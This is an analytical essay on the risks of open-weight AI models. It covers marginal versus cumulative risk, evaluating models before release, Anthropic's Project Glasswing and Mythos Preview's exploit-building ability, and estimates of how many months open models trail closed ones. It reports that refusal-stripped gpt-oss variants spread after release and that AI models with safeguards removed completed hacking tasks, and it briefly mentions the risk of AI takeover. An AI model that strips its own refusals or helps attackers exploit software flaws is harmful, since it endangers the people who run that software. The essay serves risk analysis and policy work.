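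Another limit of the study is that the rival open models received no special training, so their worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores, and gpt-oss probably added less than it appeared to. But the researchers had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work. Trials with novices test more directly whether a model helps someone in a laboratory.

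Later open models have overtaken gpt-oss. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests, and that in January 2026 Kimi K2.5 achieved the best results of any model at searching and browsing the web. OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improved models' results on biological risk tests. The gpt-oss study is therefore good evidence about one release in August 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a model as capable as Kimi K3 is safe to publish.

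### Mythos and the charge of exaggeration

People who think the danger is small often suspect developers of exaggerating it. They can point out that OpenAI found no strong evidence of the misuse it had feared from GPT-2. A more recent test is Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills alarmed Anthropic enough in April 2026 that it put more than $100 million into helping others secure their software. If that alarm was mostly marketing, an open model with the same skills would also be less worrying.

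In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). An attacker needs both to find flaws in software and to write exploits for them. Anthropic had claimed both skills for the model, and Epoch AI separated them.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had said that the two models were equally good, but Epoch AI found that they had relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or on tests too easy to show a difference between the models.

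The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. The security startup AISLE claimed even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

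These counterexamples weaken Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws, but they do little to show that the danger is small. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs, so it probably had few flaws left to find, unlike the neglected software in many hospitals and small companies. If small open models can recognise serious flaws, part of the ability has already spread. Recognising a flaw that someone else has found may also be easier than finding a new one.

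Epoch AI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview's abilities were not just hype, and that wide access to them would probably force defenders to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The British government's testers had reached a similar view in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

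The podcast host Rob Wiblin had raised the alarm about Mythos, and his organisation published an explanatory video within days of the model's announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he gave a 50/50 chance that they had been. On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about exploits but may have overstated the model's improvement in finding flaws. Open models were less capable than Mythos; Kimi K3, for example, failed to achieve code execution, in which an exploit makes the target run the attacker's commands.

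### The absence of a catastrophe

Sceptics also argued more simply that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on many tests, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. A broader version of this argument applies to open-weight models, because capable ones have been available since at least DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and no one is known to have caused a catastrophe with one.

GPT-5.5 is a poor test of open release because it is a closed model with its safeguards in place. The broader argument is stronger, but its strength depends on which prediction it is meant to refute. If open models had an 80% chance each year of enabling a catastrophe, the chance of two years without one would be only 4%. With a yearly chance of 10%, it would be 81%, and with a yearly chance of 1%, it would be 98%. Someone who initially thought 10% and 1% equally likely should still give the 10% estimate a probability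 of about 45% after two years without a catastrophe. The record is therefore strong evidence against predictions of imminent disaster but very weak evidence against a moderate risk such as 10% a year, which would still be alarming.

Most of that record also comes from weaker models. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only on 28 August 2026. If a model like that created a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe, there would still be a 97% chance of no catastrophe in the first three months. Attackers need time to learn how to use a new model, and those who run it privately leave no usage records with its developer, so investigators may not discover that it was used in an attack.

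In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that widespread catastrophic misuse had not occurred, but warned against treating its absence as evidence of safety. That goes slightly too far, because a claim of danger would be impossible to test if no period without catastrophe could weaken it. But they are right in practice that a government that waits for a catastrophe will learn of the danger when it can no longer withdraw the model. Misuse can also do harm without being catastrophic, as the sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues described had done to real people by early 2024.

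### A baseline that rises with each release

The main objection to the marginal-risk argument is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose eight open models come out in turn, each raising an attacker's odds of success by 10% over the model before it. Reviewers follow the rules and approve each release because they judge the increase minor. After the eighth release, the odds have more than doubled (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14), though no reviewer approved an increase that large. An attacker who began with a 1% chance of success now has a chance of about 2.1%.

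According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred independent experts, small increases in risk over successive releases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the tale of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water. Successive models can each pass a marginal-risk test that permits small increases, even as the total risk grows. The paper mentions a European transport principle under which a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This principle also compares new with old, but it prevents a gradual rise because it allows no increase.

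Developers do not agree on what to compare a model with. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the models available in an earlier year and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice to two, a world without modern AI or one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind's policy formally allows the company to justify a release by the small risk it adds relative to competitors. With that baseline, one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone, and GovAI warns that many companies might weaken their safeguards at once in response.

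The reply is that reviewers using a fixed baseline would blame a release for harm that was already possible. In the example, a reviewer who compared the eighth model with a world without AI would blame it for the whole 114% increase. But the first seven releases have already raised the odds to 1.95 times their starting level, and the eighth would raise them to 2.14 times. Withholding it would therefore prevent only about a sixth of the total increase. If the model also helped hospitals find their security flaws, refusing to publish it because of the other seven could do more harm than good.

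The reply is correct about what one developer can achieve by holding back one model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports it for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, where a limit should usually apply to the increase that AI causes. But the paper adds that the limit should be an absolute amount, because a percentage doesn't show the size of the harm. A 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. In the example, the eighth release adds nearly twice as much to the odds as the first did, although both count as 10%, so a limit stated as a percentage of the latest baseline allows larger increases as the danger grows.

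The reply is less useful for judging all developers together. An exchange about the blog post *Marginal risk is BS* uses an example with three developers, each with an independent 80% chance. If that is the chance of causing a disaster, the risk that at least one of them does so is 99.2%. If one developer stops, the risk is still 96%, so each can claim to add only about three percentage points. Each claim is true, but the whole risk would disappear if all three stopped. A regulator who can set rules for every developer therefore has reason to consider the total risk, even though a single company cannot change it much.

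A model can also add danger without scoring higher than other models. Wallace and colleagues admit that their comparison left out how easily people could run or fine-tune each model. An open model that matches an existing one but runs on much cheaper hardware gives more people the same ability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging an open release only by the other models available, since companies can withdraw the closed ones. If attackers can already misuse a closed model, an equally capable open release may add little danger at first, but it adds much more once the closed model's developer has repaired its safeguards.

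Even developers of open models accept part of the objection. Wallace and colleagues advised others to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small steps does not carry open models to a dangerous level. Z.ai worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI on a similar recommendation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers compare each release with existing tools and closed models, and periodically review whether the accumulated gains call for a different threshold. The threshold depends on an overall judgement of the model, its likely users and society's defences. Britain's nuclear industry, by contrast, has a numerical limit on total risk. It treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, however small the latest increase.

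## The view that spread makes early evaluation more valuable

Judging either the marginal risk or the total risk of a model requires finding out what it can do, and the timing matters a great deal when the weights are open. Some researchers and officials therefore see the spread of open-weight models as a reason for more early evaluation, which means testing models for dangerous abilities before their release, or before models of their class become widely available.

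Three arguments support this view:

- **Irreversibility:** developers cannot recall published weights, so a test is worth most before release.
- **Forecasting:** closed models show months ahead what open ones will be able to do, so a test of a closed model is also a forecast.
- **Preparation:** the lag gives defenders time to get ready, but they can use it well only if somebody has measured what is coming.

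Özcan and colleagues stress irreversibility, while Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, focuses on forecasting and preparation. AISI drew on all three arguments in its July 2026 study of the lag.

### Testing before an irreversible step

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, says that open weights come with "no undo button" and reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its trained refusals appeared after OpenAI published it. AISI likewise describes most safeguards as "lost permanently" once a developer publishes the weights. If OpenAI's own worst-case tests had revealed a serious danger before release, the company could have kept the weights private, but it could not have withdrawn them if the same finding had come a month after release.

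An invented example shows how much the timing can matter. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, releasing it will do 1,000 units of harm, and in either case it will bring 100 units of benefit. Without a test the developer would publish the weights, because the expected harm is only 50. A test costs 2 units and catches 80% of dangerous models, so it has a 4% chance of finding a danger (0.05 × 0.8). When it does, the developer withholds the model, which prevents 1,000 units of harm and gives up 100 of benefit. The expected gain from testing is:

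0.04 × 900 − 2 = 34

Now suppose the model is closed, and the developer would notice the misuse and withdraw the model after 100 units of harm, before it had brought much benefit. The test then prevents only those 100 units:

0.04 × 100 − 2 = 2

The same test is worth 17 times as much before an open release as before a closed one. It also remains worthwhile at a higher rate of false alarms. If the test wrongly blocks a share *f* of safe models, the lost benefit is 95*f*, which cancels the whole gain when *f* reaches about 36% for the open model but only about 2% for the closed one. In practice, a false alarm should lose less benefit than this, because a developer that has held back a safe model can test it again and publish it later.

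The futility argument enters through the other developers. Let *q* be the probability that a rival would release an equivalent open model anyway. Blocking the first model then achieves nothing in that share of cases, and the gain from testing becomes:

36(1 − *q*) − 2

If *q* is 50%, the gain is still 16. It reaches zero only when *q* is about 94%. For an ability that many companies are close to reaching, *q* could be that high over two or three years, though it may be much lower over the next few months. A test may therefore delay the spread of an ability even if it cannot prevent it.

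Even a test that blocks nothing can be worth running if it warns defenders. Suppose a rival is certain to publish (*q* is 100%), but a positive result lets hospitals and software companies prepare, which prevents a share *w* of the harm. The gain is then 40*w* − 2, so the test is worthwhile if the warning prevents more than 5% of the harm.

### Closed models as a forecast of open ones

The idea of treating the lag as a warning period predates the hacking models of 2026. Toner argued for it in 2025, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, on the basis of cost trends. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Work that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

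Policies can therefore have what Toner calls frontier targets or fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target, such as knowing who is building the most powerful systems, can watch a few enormous clusters of chips. A government with a fixed-capability target, such as stopping terrorists from ever getting AI help with smallpox, has to control one particular ability as it becomes cheaper. Toner compares this second task to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where building one takes less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land falls under suspicion.

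That is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation, and Toner agrees with them that trying to keep such abilities scarce indefinitely would be ineffective and a threat to freedom. But she thinks AI may well make catastrophic attacks much easier. She also thinks many open-source advocates stop once they have shown that controls would fail, and "that doesn't help at all with the underlying problem!" *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and so called for more work on adaptation.

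Toner calls the time available an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. Developers can lengthen it by keeping new abilities closed for a while, which Toner supports. Evaluators can also lengthen it by making the start earlier. Suppose a closed model gains an ability in January and an open model matches it five months later, in June. If testers recognise the ability only in March, defenders have three months. If trials on an earlier model made it foreseeable the previous October, they have eight.

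Her example of such an early signal is uplift trials, in which AI companies measure how much a model helps people with the steps towards a biological weapon. By 2025 she thought the results were clear enough to say that the buffer had begun for one threat, novices making known pathogens. She suggests using a buffer for large public projects, few of which depend on controlling who has the model. They include helping power and water companies rework their security, building the newest models into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

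In April 2026, Anthropic's Logan Graham estimated that abilities like those of Mythos could spread in as little as six months. AISI warned in July that its measurements of open models' lag, then 4 to 7 months, did not predict whether those models would repeat the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 the next month. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), counts it among the similarly capable models that Glasswing was meant to get ahead of. If this is right, Graham correctly foresaw which ability would spread, but even his shortest estimate was too long.

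Tests of a closed model can also produce a wrong forecast if its safeguards are on. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 under different levels of protection. The safeguards for ordinary customers blocked every task on the first prompt, but without safeguards the model completed 34. An outside tester with an ordinary account would have recorded a score of zero and learned almost nothing about what an open model of the same ability could do for an attacker. Testing closed models works as a forecast only if developers give evaluators versions without the safeguards.

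Toner acknowledges that tests of closed models cannot account for the possibility that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes an open model already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is a mild example, since Z.ai built it by further training the same base model used for GLM-5.2. She also doubts that a strategy of adapting over time would work if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived together, and she does not extend the strategy to loss of control.

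### When a dangerous result should stop a release

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wants thorough tests but does not think every alarming result should keep weights private. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) responded to Anthropic's announcement that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons.

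Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had it. Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a terrible pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt stresses that the figure is a very uncertain judgement. One reader, Vasco Grilo, compared it with the record since 1900, which implies about 2.4 million expected deaths from epidemics a year at today's population, a total that Greenblatt's estimate would raise by about 4%.

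Despite that toll, Greenblatt advises people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects open weights to reduce it a little by letting independent researchers study and retrain capable models and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. With a risk that high, even a small reduction could prevent more deaths than the releases cause. He would not campaign for the releases either, because they mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit.

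The conclusion depends heavily on that 30%. Greenblatt values the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. Someone who accepts his other numbers but thinks takeover very unlikely should therefore want these models withheld.

Greenblatt's advice also changes as models improve. He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. To apply that rule, a developer has to know whether its model has reached either threshold. He therefore calls it "unacceptable" for companies not to test effectively for weapons risks, even when he thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh the harms. If a test finds a risk, the developer can also respond without withholding the model. Removing virology from the training data,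 for instance, might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, although a determined attacker could train the model on that material again.

### Project Glasswing

Defenders had 143 days to prepare in 2026, between the start of Anthropic's Project Glasswing on 7 April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. Through Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software so that they could find flaws in it before attackers had a similar model. The project later grew to roughly 200 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and the Linux Foundation, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The release of GLM-5.3's weights followed a two-week delay that Baptista and Chen of Reuters compared to Glasswing.

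The partners found flaws very quickly, including more than 10,000 by 22 May that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also ran its own scans of open-source software. For wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, Mythos Preview built an exploit that could forge the certificates browsers use to recognise a genuine site, which would have let an attacker run a perfect copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw. The Hacker News reported that by July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities. Anthropic had survey answers from only some of the partners and believed the true number was at least five times higher.

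Fixing the flaws went much more slowly, especially in open-source projects that depend on volunteers. Anthropic's (2026) public tally of its own open-source scanning, which excludes the partners' work, shows where the process slows down.

| Stage | Flaws, as of 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
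| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and a patch protects people only after they install it. Some of the unpatched flaws may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check.

The position was worse by early September, days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights let attackers download a comparable tool. Maintainers had received only about a tenth of the 26,153 suspected flaws in open-source code then on Anthropic's list, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, also noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches while its detailed public ledger listed 202.

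Part of the delay comes from an industry convention that a researcher who reports a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, so that the maintainer can prepare a fix. Any flaw that Anthropic reported after 30 May was still within those 90 days when GLM-5.3's weights appeared. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers were already dealing with a large number of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

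Organisations that own their code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on the weaker but publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference mainly to the fact that companies could fix their own software without waiting for volunteers. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which Anthropic published in June, sets out a plan to shift the company's support gradually from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and installing the patches.

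The other constraint was that defenders needed approval to use the lag fully. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the models it sells to everyone block most security work. The company widened its approval scheme on 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3's weights appeared. The scheme now has three levels. The lowest is for tasks such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, but the safeguards still blocked 46 of the 50 tasks in Anthropic's test at that level. They blocked none at the next level, which is for teams authorised to attack systems in order to test them.

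Glasswing therefore supports the preparation argument for large organisations with approved access, their own code and the staff to repair it. For volunteer projects, a few months was enough to find the flaws but not to fix most of them. A longer window and more people to write and check patches would both have helped.

### Whether anyone acts on the results

Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that evaluators have any power over a release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026, 22 days after anyone could download the model. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came 20 days after the weights were released. Neither could have stopped the release, and a US agency has no authority over a Chinese developer anyway. Özcan and colleagues complain that the decision to publish rests solely on the developer's judgement. They point out that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and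 Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The researchers want shared standards under which more capable models face stricter conditions before release.

Until such standards exist, most government tests of open models will work only as warnings. In the invented example, a warning alone was worth the cost if it prevented more than 5% of the harm, so a test is less valuable when the government can't act on the result, but it still has value. Having the power to act without good tests also causes problems. If the US government had compared Fable 5 with open models before its June order, it would have learned that attackers already had the ability in question.

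A warning helps only if people act on it. After the April models, governments issued what AISI describes as international warnings to act, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to improve their basic security. But many systems will not change in a few months, whatever the warning. One expert quoted by SecureWorld points to old networked cameras, door controls and heating systems, whose owners often do not know what they have installed and rarely update it. Özcan and colleagues suggest sending test results to bodies that already advise such owners or watch for particular threats, such as NATO's cyber defence centre and the scientific board of the chemical weapons watchdog. These bodies could also tell evaluators which abilities to test for.

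Like Narayanan and Kapoor, a Lawfare article puts defence ahead of restrictions. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This argues against using tests to block releases, but it makes tests more important as warnings. A government with limited money has to decide which systems to protect first, so it needs to know which attacks are about to become easy.

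### Evaluations as marketing

Critics have suspected that Glasswing, too, is marketing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain in detail. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Garrity has tested the claims against public records. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of that year's total. Attackers were known to have used only two. His September review had found that Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and rated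 another six low severity.

These results are good evidence that Anthropic's early severity figures were too high, but weaker evidence that the window achieved little. Garrity counted just 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, which covers Anthropic's own open-source scanning. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) treated that count as the result of the whole project, but Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in one version of Firefox. The low number of exploited flaws could mean that the flaws were unimportant, that defenders fixed the worst ones in time, or that attackers had not yet found them.

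In Garrity's ledger count, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,650 between September and November. He attributes the rise to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If other researchers can find these flaws independently, some attackers probably can too, so each month of delay leaves less time to fix them before attackers can use them.

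Testers with no commercial interest in a model are the best protection against marketing. AISI, for instance, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's review upheld only part of what Anthropic had claimed. Outside testers need developers to give them early access, because once an open-weight model is available for everyone to check, its developer can no longer take it back.

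## How many months open models trail closed ones

Safeguards on closed models and warnings to defenders are more useful when open models lag further behind. Estimates made in 2026 put the lag at about two to ten months. The newest is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which on 3 December put the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Much of the disagreement comes from how analysts compute the lag and which abilities they test.

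### Matching scores and timing thresholds

Raschka takes a new open model's score, finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high, and subtracts the dates. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the model scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days.

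The lag between open and closed models grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. If open developers publish a new model every four months, and each one is two months behind when it comes out, the lag climbs from two months to six before it drops again, and it averages four. A lag measured on release day is the low point of this cycle, so it will usually be shorter than the average over a year.

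Matching models by score also leaves out how far ahead the best closed model is. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. And it ignores the score levels that an open model skips. For example, one closed model might score 50 in January and another 60 in April. If the first open model to pass 50 arrives in June with a score of 60, matching gives a lag of two months, even though people waited five months for an open model that could score 50.

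Analysts can measure both waits by choosing a series of benchmark scores as thresholds and counting the time between the first closed model passing each one and the first open model doing so. With thresholds at 50 and 60, the average wait in the example is three and a half months. In a real case, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed several of the same thresholds 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025.

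This method has flaws too. If no open model has passed a threshold yet, the average leaves out that wait, even though it may turn out to be the longest. If nobody ran a benchmark on the first open model that could have passed, the recorded wait is too long. Luck also affects the results, because the first model to pass a threshold often did so on an unusually good run. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass early by luck.

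### The main estimates

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

The second figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. An open model could therefore count as caught up even if it was probably somewhat worse. If Epoch AI had required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

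The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open models were 8 points behind on average (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closed models take about 7 months to gain 8 points (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

AISI found that two open models from the first half of 2026 trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3 in October, based on a separate Epoch AI index of hacking ability.

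Anthropic's account implies a shorter lag than Epoch AI's estimate. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 4.7 months (143 days) after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic has an interest in showing that dangerous abilities spread quickly, and two models that can both build complete exploits may not be equally good at it. The date of measurement may also explain part of the difference, since Epoch AI published its estimate on 16 October, 6.3 months after the Mythos Preview announcement.

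The estimated lag varies with the ability tested. Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate, and estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Source | Period or date | Ability | Lag |
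|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3.5 months |
| AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
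| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

### Four lags for GLM-5.2

Estimates of the lag can differ even for a single open model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and three groups of analysts matched it to four closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest lag, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a different index from Raschka's.

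| Test | Closed model with a similar result | Release of that model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's overall rating | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| AISI's long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

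GLM-5.2 did well on short hacking tasks, but on a long attack it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for a while and then stopped making progress. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

The overall ratings combine different tests in different ways. CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results, assuming that the chance of success is:

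*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted its overall rating to 15 benchmarks and 35 models. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise that chance to about 91%. Tests that every strong model passes do little to separate them. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 and four rivals all scored between 95% and 99%. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the harder tests, and choosing different ones can change which closed model GLM-5.2 matches.

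Closed models also come out at intervals, so a small change in an open model's score can change its estimated lag by months. GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.4, released 84 days later, scored 156.1. The scores differ by only 2.4 points, and each has an uncertainty range about ten points wide. Some of the error affects both models equally, so the difference between them is more certain than those ranges suggest. Even so, an open model scoring around 155 could plausibly match either one.

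The lag *L* in the earlier formula for how many attacks a safeguard prevents therefore depends on what the attacker needs. For GLM-5.2, the better estimate is about four months for an attacker who needs help with one short step, and closer to seven for one who wants a model to run a whole attack alone.

### Errors that shorten or lengthen the lag

Benchmark contamination, in which test questions get into a model's training data, makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Training on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test can have a similar effect, even if developers haven't seen the questions. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on benchmarks with private questions, and suspects that open-model developers train harder for the public benchmarks.

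GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, a private test CAISI created, the scores were 42% and 78%. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because PortBench may be harder. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But on PortBench it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was already more than four months old.

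Comparing when open and closed models reached the same scores supports the same conclusion. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The estimate for private tests may be somewhat too high, because closed developers had some access to a few of the supposedly private tests.

Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, because models score below their best when testers put little effort into prompts, tools and settings. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Some hosting companies also run open models with errors that lower their scores. To avoid this, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked that it could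 reproduce some of Z.ai's published results.

Safeguards can lower a closed model's score. According to Mozilla, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers receive them, with weaker models taking over sensitive requests. That is reasonable for a buyer choosing a product, but it makes closed models look less capable, and open models' lag look shorter, than testing the models alone would. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the closed models without the external filters.

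Nearly all these estimates count from a closed model's public release, although its developer has had it for longer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. It also works through a case in which Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. If Fable 5's abilities existed by then, Amazon's Ergo trailed them by 289 days, rather than the 175 that Raschka measured. Open developers also hold finished models for a time, so the gap between laboratories is probably smaller than 289 days. Public release dates are the right ones for judging what attackers can do, because attackers cannot use a model that nobody has released.

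### Distillation

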